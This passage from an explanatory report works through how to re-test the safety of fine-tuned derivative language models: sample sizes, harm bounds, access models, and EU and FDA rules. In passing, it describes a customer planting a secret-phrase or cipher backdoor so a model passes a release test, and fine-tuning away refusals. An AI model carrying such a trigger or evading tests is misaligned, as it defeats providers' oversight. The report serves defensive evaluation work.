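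A model's score can also vary when its training is repeated. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with different seeds and found a spread about twice the 3.4-point sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, ran one model three times and found standard deviations below half a point. Those runs used the same weights and a temperature of zero, so they couldn't measure variation from training or from the choice of questions. Neither study measured safety, but the distinction between rerunning a model and retraining it applies to safety tests too.

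If a customer will deploy one particular derivative, the developer needs to test only those weights, because other seeds don't affect their harm bound. Other seeds matter if the claim is about a fine-tuning recipe, as when the customer retrains every week. If five runs all pass, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 45% of future runs would fail. Lowering that figure to 5% takes 59 passing runs. Fraser and colleagues paid $37.95 for one run of GPT-4o-mini on Dolly, so 59 would cost about $2,240 before any testing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises reporting the score of every run, since the best run differs from the others only by luck.

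### How many prompts the retest needs

With no harmful response in 3,000 random prompts, the reference model had a harm bound of 0.1%. Suppose the developer accepts 0.2% for the derivative. A clean result then needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.002)} \approx 1{,}500 \text{ prompts}.$$

The test is short, but it fails many acceptable models. A derivative with a true harm rate of 0.1% is well within the new limit, but it has only about a 22% chance ($0.999^{1500}$) of giving no harmful response in 1,500 attempts. A larger test can allow a few harmful responses and still support the same bound.

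| Prompts | Harmful responses allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 | 22% | 86% |
| 3,150 | 2 | 39% | more than 99% |
| 5,260 | 5 | 57% | more than 99% |
| 9,720 | 12 | 82% | more than 99% |

The developer must choose a row before starting, because adding prompts after a failure until the model passes would give a bad model extra chances. The developer can plan for a second attempt by dividing the 5% error between the two tests. To pass the first test without a failure, the model would then have to get through about 1,850 prompts instead of about 1,500.

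A developer with many customers has to allow for luck across all of them. If 1,000 derivatives each had a harm rate just above 0.1%, about 50 would pass a clean test of 3,000 prompts. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5%, each test may have an error of only 0.005%, which takes

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/1000)}{\ln(1 - 0.001)} \approx 9{,}900 \text{ prompts}$$

without a harmful response. This holds even if every derivative gets the same prompts. The total is 9.9 million responses instead of 3 million, and a very safe model with a harm rate of 0.01% would still fail 63% of the time.

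Testing the derivatives together takes much less work but gives a weaker result. If the developer sends each of 3,000 prompts to a derivative chosen at random and gets no harmful response, the average harm rate across all 1,000 derivatives is below 0.1%. But one derivative that complied with every harmful request would raise that average by only 0.1 percentage points.

The developer also cannot test one kind of harm and assume that the others changed in the same way. In Han and Takahashi's audit of public models, a cybersecurity derivative of Llama-3.2-1B became 16 points safer on requests for help with cyberattacks but 2 points less safe on other harmful requests. Its general ability score fell by 10 points, so part of the safety improvement may be due to lost ability. Seth and colleagues built their auditing library around several benchmarks because they consider a single one unreliable.

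### Comparing the two models prompt by prompt

A developer who wants to know whether the harm rate has changed, and by how much, can give both models the same prompts. Prompts on which the models agree say nothing about the change. If $b$ is the share of prompts on which only the derivative responds harmfully and $c$ the share on which only the reference model does, the change in the harm rate is $b - c$, and its standard error is

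$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the harm rate rises from 30% to 33%, as it might with a strict judge. If each model gets a separate random set of prompts, the developer would need about 3,800 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If both models get the same prompts, and the derivative is newly harmful on 4% of them and newly safe on 1%, about 430 prompts are enough.

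Pairing shortens the test only if some prompts are consistently more dangerous than others. If every prompt had the same 30% chance of drawing a harmful response from the reference model, the two models would disagree at random and pairing would not help. When the temperature is above zero, averaging several responses per prompt reduces this random disagreement. Pairing also can't shorten the clean test in the running example, because the reference model gave no harmful responses on those prompts. Every harmful response from the derivative therefore counts as new, and the bound depends only on the derivative's count.

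### What the old prompts can't reveal

The school chatbot may have gained abilities that the original evaluation didn't cover. If the developer lets it send emails, a text-only evaluation can't show whether it would send a pupil's records to a stranger. The developer would have to test it with simulated email accounts. Training on chemistry lessons might leave the harm rate unchanged but make each harmful response more accurate, so the retest should also measure knowledge of dangerous subjects.

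A good place to start with new prompts is the customer's own material, which testers can use to write harmful requests in the vocabulary of the lessons and harmless questions near the training topics. Li, Dai and colleagues found that prompts close to the training data tended to get the most malicious answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes two tools for producing test cases in larger numbers. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests a model in conversations that resemble real use, and Bloom generates scenarios for a behaviour the tester specifies.

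The test prompts also need varied wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful response was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

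The developer should keep the random sample separate from prompts chosen because they seemed likely to cause failures. Those prompts help find failures, but counting them would make the harm rate meaningless.

### Estimating rare behaviours

A prompt that gets a safe response once may get a harmful one if the model is sampled thousands of times. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests and found that its most probable response was harmful for 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

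The method estimates such small probabilities with less sampling. It creates an unsafe version of the model by pushing the model's internal activations in a direction that makes it comply more often. It then samples responses to one prompt from this unsafe version and applies importance weighting, with the unsafe version in place of the reference model.

Suppose half of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each harmful response is 5,000 times less probable under the derivative than under the unsafe version. The derivative's estimated rate of harmful responses is then $0.5 / 5{,}000$, or 0.01%. At that rate, ordinary sampling from the derivative would take 10,000 attempts on average to produce one harmful response. Importance weighting failed on the old evaluation log because the log contained no harmful responses to reweight, but the sample from the unsafe version contains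 250.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples and needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues also used estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst risks among the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so the two groups probably shared most of their original requests, and the test provides little evidence about requests on new subjects. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it will probably underestimate any harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

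Eshra and colleagues' method, RareTrap, needs only the model's responses. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, and makes small changes to them to find others at least as severe. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts represent the worst 1% after two rounds. If a fifth of their responses then cross the failure threshold, the estimated rate is 0.2%. The method worked with as few as 200 responses, but the team tested it only on overlong and repetitive output. Its random prompts are also unlike real ones, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use. For harmful requests, it would need a judge that gives partial scores, because the search can't start if nearly every response scores zero.

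### When a short test is enough

A constraint on fine-tuning and a clean test of 1,500 random prompts are enough if all of these conditions hold:

- The developer knows that training started from the evaluated weights, and knows the data and settings.
- The data contains no large group of high-risk examples, and the divergence on safety prompts stayed within a limit set in advance.
- The derivative answers safety prompts coherently, in a form that the judge can grade.
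- It will have the same kinds of users, languages and tools as the reference model in the original evaluation.
- A harm rate of 0.2% is acceptable for the harms in question.

The short test's 1,500 prompts provide the harm bound but include few examples of each kind of harm. The constraint matters here because it gives some reason to think that behaviour outside the sample hasn't changed much either. Testers should also run a few hundred prompts from the customer's field as a separate search for failures.

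If a derivative meets every condition but gives one harmful response, the developer can move to a larger test planned in advance, since most models with a true rate of 0.1% would fail the short test. The developer needs to run the full evaluation if any condition fails or if the law requires it. The full evaluation is also necessary for harms so severe that one response in 500 would be far too many, such as usable instructions for a biological weapon.

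## Deciding what fine-tuning access to give customers

A provider is a developer that sells or shares access to its model. It can limit or test fine-tuning only if it runs the training or the finished model, so how much access it gives customers determines which safety methods it can use. Four arrangements are common.

| Access | What the provider can enforce | What is left of the original harm bound | What the customer loses |
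|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | The weights stay as they are | All of it, for prompts like those in the test | Results that only training can produce |
| Hosted fine-tuning with fixed limits | Data checks, training settings, limits on outputs and weights | A loose bound based on the measured divergence | Some accuracy and the choice of settings |
| Hosted fine-tuning with free settings and a release test | Data checks and the power to withhold the model | Nothing, but the test can give a new bound | Some time, and the model itself if it fails |
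| Possession of the weights | Hardening beforehand, and licence terms | Nothing once the customer trains the model | The provider's testing, which the customer must replace |

### Prompting without fine-tuning

If customers can only write prompts, the model they use is the one that was evaluated, but their prompts may differ from those in the evaluation. For example, a school might tell its chatbot to play a character from a novel. That instruction becomes part of every conversation with the chatbot, and the harm bound covers those conversations only if the evaluation included similar system prompts. A provider with many customers can draw the system prompts for its evaluation at random from those in use.

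OpenAI is moving its customers towards this arrangement. In August 2023 it opened a platform where customers could upload data and fine-tune GPT-3.5 themselves. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models there. In May 2026 it began closing the platform, on a schedule set out in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7. Those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

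The reasons OpenAI gave developers for shutting down self-serve fine-tuning concern demand and cost, not safety. In an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses require fine-tuning.

Other companies still promote fine-tuning. Mistral AI tells customers that fine-tuning works significantly better than prompting and can teach a model new facts. The company also claims that a fine-tuned model typically beats a larger one and costs less to run because it doesn't need a long prompt. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) argues that fine-tuning, unlike prompts and retrieved documents, changes a model's behaviour.

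All three companies are describing their own products, and none backs these statements with a controlled comparison. They may also have different customers in mind. OpenAI compares fine-tuning with prompting its newest large models, which can follow a complicated format after reading a description of it. Mistral's argument about cost matters most to a customer who wants a small model to answer very many similar requests. Without fine-tuning, that customer might have to pay for a larger model or send the same long instructions with every request.

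Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss argues that a few companies, such as Cognition and the maker of Cursor, which sell AI coding tools, train models more than ever, while most engineers have turned to improving the prompts and software around the model. If he is right, the providers that still offer fine-tuning will have fewer, more expert customers, which will make it easier to test each derivative thoroughly.

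OpenAI's existing customers will also need new evaluations, because a fine-tuned model stays available only until OpenAI retires the model it came from. For derivatives of GPT-4.1 nano, that happens on October 23, 2026. Their owners will then have to move to a different reference model, and tests of the old derivative won't apply to it. OpenAI is also closing its Evals platform, where customers ran their own tests, on November 30, 2026. Anyone who wants to compare the replacement with the old model should save the test prompts, the judge's instructions and the results before then.

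### Hosted fine-tuning with fixed limits

A provider that runs the training program can build in any of the limits on outputs and weights, and the customer can't remove them. The provider can also cap the learning rate and the number of steps, mix safety examples into the customer's data, and stop a run if the model's responses to safety prompts are getting worse.

None of this gives a tight bound on harm for a language model. It gives the provider a useful reason to expect less damage, but that expectation has to be checked.

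Some features of a hosted service can also weaken a limit. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, a training job can start from a model that the customer has already fine-tuned. Several small changes could therefore add up to a large one, so the program should measure divergence from the model that the provider evaluated, not from the model each job starts with. OpenAI also saves a usable copy after each of the last three epochs. An earlier copy can behave differently from the final one, so the provider needs to check whichever copy the customer deploys.

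A single limit for all customers would be a poor choice because some tasks require the model to change more than others. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, the chance constraint reduced accuracy only slightly in sentiment classification but a great deal in maths. A provider could start every customer on a tight limit and loosen it for those who show, with measurements, that it reduces accuracy on their task and who accept a larger safety test.

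### Hosted fine-tuning with a test before release

OpenAI and Microsoft both rely on checks before and after training. When a customer's training job finishes, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions, sexual content involving minors and advice on committing crimes. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many examples fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. In *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI also promised to run automated safety tests on fine-tuned models continuously and to monitor how customers used them.

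The March 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service describes a similar process. A filter checks the training data, and the job fails if the filter finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer receives a list of the categories involved and doesn't pay for the failed job. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. According to Sawers, Google still offers managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude.

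A customer can't calculate a harm bound from a pass in OpenAI's test, because the guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of examples. If a category had 100 random prompts and the model gave no harmful responses, the bound for that category would be about 3%. A bound of 0.2% in each of the 13 categories would require about 1,500 harmless responses per category, or 19,500 in total. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

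The responses for a safety test are cheap to generate. In 2024 OpenAI charged $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned GPT-4o. If each prompt has 100 tokens and each response 300, a test of 1,500 prompts costs about $7 at those prices, and the largest test in the earlier table, with 9,720 prompts, costs about $47. The judge adds to both figures. By comparison, training GPT-4o on 1,000 examples of the same length for three epochs cost $30. Running the larger test on 100,000 derivatives would cost a provider about $4.7 million, but the provider could include this in the price of each fine-tuning job.

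The checks can also reject acceptable models. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses. One model passed the safety test, but another failed after being trained later on the same data with the same settings and random seed. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring. In another thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file that its own public moderation model did not flag. Nobody has verified either account, and two complaints are not enough to show how common such errors are. But they suggest that a provider should record the version of the test with every result and give customers a way to appeal.

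More seriously, an attacker can prepare for a release test. A customer could train a model to answer harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase or are written in a cipher. A random sample of ordinary requests would almost certainly include no such requests, so the model would pass. The harm bound would be correct for the prompts in the test but wouldn't cover prompts that use the phrase or cipher. The provider's best chance of catching this is to look for strange patterns in the training data and monitor the model in use, which it can do only while it hosts the model.

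### Possession of the weights

Some companies host the training and then give the customer the fine-tuned weights. Crusoe, a cloud computing company, launched such a service in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026), the customer chooses an open-weight model, uploads a dataset and receives the new weights, which can run on Crusoe's servers or anywhere else. Crusoe's marketing emphasizes speed, cost and ownership of the weights.

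A service that fine-tunes open-weight models could test each fine-tuned model and withhold the ones that fail. That would catch accidents, which probably account for most of the damage from ordinary customers. It wouldn't stop anyone determined to remove the safeguards, because they could download the same original model and train it on their own computers.

The model's original developer has even less control. It can harden the model before release, but the hardened models in TamperBench still failed against determined tampering. It can also attach conditions to the licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model. Permissive open-source licences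 such as Apache 2.0 and MIT covered 61.4% of the models. These licences grant broad rights to use and modify a work, which leaves little room for restrictions.

Even when a model has a use policy, the policy may be hard to enforce. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and never accepted. Developers also usually can't see what people do with open-weight models. Asking users to accept the terms before downloading would help with the legal problem, but someone who wants to strip out the safeguards can still break the agreement.

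The most useful evaluation before releasing weights is to assume the safeguards will fail, train them away in a private copy, and measure how much harm that copy could do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, its open-weight models, before releasing them in August 2025. If the copy can't give useful help with a weapon, later damage to the released model's refusals matters much less. But the result depends on the testing team's skill, and an outsider with better data or more time may train a more harmful copy.

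### European rules on modified models

European rules set out one way to decide who is legally responsible for a modified model and another to decide how much evaluation it needs.

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Very little fine-tuning comes close to this threshold. For a given model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to exceed the threshold. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models is about 1/16,000 of that.

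The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid burdening every small company that adapts a model, but it's a poor guide to safety. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, so a customer below the threshold has no grounds to assume the original evaluation still applies.

The rules on evaluation are closer to the idea of a behavioural envelope. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with systemic risk, a status it presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice, also from July 2025. The Code allows a provider to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full risk assessment. For each type of risk, the conditions are roughly these:

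- The provider knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison.
- The new model doesn't create any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on short benchmarks relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences.
- The provider knows of no other change, including a change to the safeguards, that it could expect to increase the risk.

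A provider that meets these conditions can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for that risk, but it still has to run the benchmarks on the new model. The Code therefore allows old evidence to replace only part of an evaluation.

The condition about safeguards is the hardest for fine-tuned models to satisfy. A model fine-tuned to tutor maths may score no higher than its reference model on a biology benchmark and still refuse far fewer requests about weapons. The provider therefore has to test refusals too before it can honestly claim to know of no change that increases the risk. A customer that fine-tunes someone else's closed model may know too little about the reference model to make the comparison.

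Customers who use open models may also lack the original results. The AI Act requires providers to give technical documentation to companies that build on their models, but Chae and colleagues note that this duty generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. In their sample, 75.2% of models had some safety-specific information on their model card, the page that describes a model to its users. Many of these safety sections only warned that a model might produce harmful content, without describing any test, and customers can't reuse an evaluation that hasn't been described.

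### Approving changes in advance

US regulation of medical devices is a working example of how to handle frequent updates. In December 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a device at the same time as the device itself. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 applies this to devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan doesn't need to apply again for each change.

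Suppose a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could set out a fixed procedure, which the FDA judges once. The company would retrain the software on images from each new scanner and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as before without raising more false alarms.

Under the FDA's policy, a plan for modifying an AI device includes performance tests with pass marks, and the manufacturer runs them on the modified version before releasing it. The agreement about how to make and check a change carries over from the original approval, but the manufacturer still has to collect new evidence. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues overstate this requirement when they cite the policy as a demand for updates that are provably safe in advance, which their certificates are meant to provide.

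A fine-tuning provider could adopt the same system, whether or not a regulator asked for it. Its plan would specify:

- the kinds of data customers may use, and how the provider screens them
- the largest learning rate, number of steps and divergence from the evaluated model
- the safety prompts, judge, sample size and pass limit for the release test
- what happens after a failure, including how many further attempts a customer gets

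An outside evaluator could review the plan and a sample of the derivatives made under it. That would be much less work than reviewing every derivative.

This probably won't work as well for chatbots. A medical device has a narrow purpose, and its manufacturer chooses the training data and makes the changes. A fine-tuning service takes data from thousands of customers, some of whom may be trying to get around the checks. It's also much easier to tell whether a tumour detector has become worse than whether a general chatbot has. The plan best suits a narrow group of similar fine-tuning jobs, such as training tutors on school lessons, where the provider can predict the data and how a model might fail.

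### Can a derivative inherit an evaluation?

Chae and colleagues take the strict position that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models. They propose publishing a safety card with the weights of an open-weight model, stating that the card's results apply only to that release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model should evaluate it again, even if the changes seem minor, and replace or update the card.

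The paper surveys documentation and doesn't measure how fine-tuning affects safety. Other studies support the warning, though, because neither the subject of harmless data nor the original model's score reliably predicted which models would become less safe. The owner of a derivative therefore can't assume that it is still as safe as the original.

The card's proposed remedy is weaker than its warning, because its minimum recommendation is a spot-check of important safety scenarios, with numerical benchmarks optional. If a developer tried 20 random harmful requests and the model refused them all, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses would be about 14%. A test this small might detect that a model had largely stopped refusing, but it would miss a rise in that rate from 0.1% to 2% about two-thirds of the time.

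Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that repeating a complete evaluation after every update is often impractical because it takes too much computation or time, or because the original data is no longer available. Their certified regions are meant to make this unnecessary. They suggest that such proofs could also serve as evidence for regulators and as a basis for enforceable terms of use for people who fine-tune a provider's model.

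How much a provider saves by inheriting evaluation results depends on the kind of evaluation. Testing how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests costs $7 to $47 for the responses, which is cheap enough to repeat for every derivative. Other evaluations are slow and expensive, such as those in which biologists spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from a model, or testers build a simulated company to see what an agent does with access to its systems. A provider can't repeat these for hundreds of thousands of models, so inheriting the results would be very valuable.

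Providers have good reason to want a fine-tuned model to inherit the original model's safety evaluation, but the evidence that it can is weak. Nobody has certified a useful region for a model that writes text, so a provider can't currently rely on such a proof. Even a valid proof would cover only the behaviour in the original test, and a fine-tuned model may be put to a new use that the test didn't include.

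A reasonable compromise is to decide separately for each part of the evaluation whether to keep its result after fine-tuning. Evidence that a model lacks some knowledge should be more likely to stay valid than evidence that it refuses to share that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, did no better on biology questions after training on unrelated text, and training on school maths is just as unlikely to teach a model how to make a pathogen. If the provider has checked the fine-tuning data, it can reasonably keep an expensive finding that the reference model didn't know enough to help.

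This works only if the original test measured what the model knew. A model may do badly on dangerous questions because it refuses to answer or because its safety training suppresses the knowledge, and harmless fine-tuning can undo both. A provider that wants to reuse a finding about knowledge should therefore have tested a copy of the reference model with its safeguards trained away.

Every fine-tuned model needs a new test of its refusals and of any behaviour related to the customer's subject. For agents, the provider might reuse an earlier evaluation if the fine-tuned model has the same tools and passes a smaller set of simulated tasks, but there is little evidence yet on how well this works.

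### Choosing access for a maths tutor

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, as a maths tutor for schools. It expects a million questions a month and can't afford a large model. In Entesari and Fazlyab's results for a model of this size, the fine-tuning limit that kept the harm rate at its starting level also kept accuracy at 26.7%, compared with 63.3% without a limit. Under that limit, the company would get a slightly worse tutor than the model it started with.

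The provider should first ask the company to try prompting. Large models now solve school maths problems without fine-tuning, and the company may be able to afford a somewhat larger one. The company sets a minimum accuracy and a maximum price per question, then tests whether a few models and prompts meet both limits. If one does, the original evaluation still applies, provided it covered system prompts for tutoring.

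If none is, the provider should consider how closely the experiment resembles this customer's situation. Half of the experiment's training examples were harmful, while the company's lessons shouldn't contain any. With 5% harmful data, a looser method kept almost all of the accuracy but added a few points of harm. The provider can screen the lessons, so the strictest limit is probably unnecessary. It still needs a limit and a test, because ordinary maths problems alone made the models in Goel and colleagues' experiments more harmful.

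The provider must then decide how much harm to accept. Suppose the tutor gets 1,000 harmful requests a month, one in every 1,000 questions. It would give about two harmful responses a month at a harm rate of 0.2%, and about 20 at 2%. But under the strict limit it would give 366,000 fewer correct answers a month, if the pupils' questions were like those in the benchmark. By this count, almost any increase in harm looks worthwhile.

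But the two numbers aren't comparable, because a wrong answer wastes a few minutes, while a response that encourages a child to hurt themselves could be catastrophic. The provider should first set the harm limit based on the worst responses the tutor might plausibly give, then look for the most accurate model that meets it. It might accept a 0.2% rate of rude language but require a much larger test for self-harm.

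The provider can then train three versions, with loose, medium and tight limits on divergence. It compares their accuracy on maths problems that weren't in the training data and runs the safety test on the most accurate version first. If that version fails, it tests the next most accurate. To keep the overall confidence at 95% with up to three attempts, a version passes only if it gives no harmful responses to about 2,050 new prompts, instead of 1,500. At the GPT-4o prices, all three tests together would cost about $30, excluding the cost of the judge.

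If only the tight version passes, the company has to decide whether its accuracy is worth paying for. Often it won't be, and prompting a larger model will be the better choice. The provider shouldn't loosen the harm limit to make another version pass.

The company might also ask for the weights so that the tutor can run on school computers without an internet connection. The provider can do the fine-tuning itself rather than hand over the original model, then test the result and deliver those weights with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The new harm bound stays valid while the checksum matches and the schools use the tutor in the way the provider tested. If the company trains the tutor on next year's lessons or compresses the weights to fit on cheaper computers, the bound won't apply to the new version until someone tests it.
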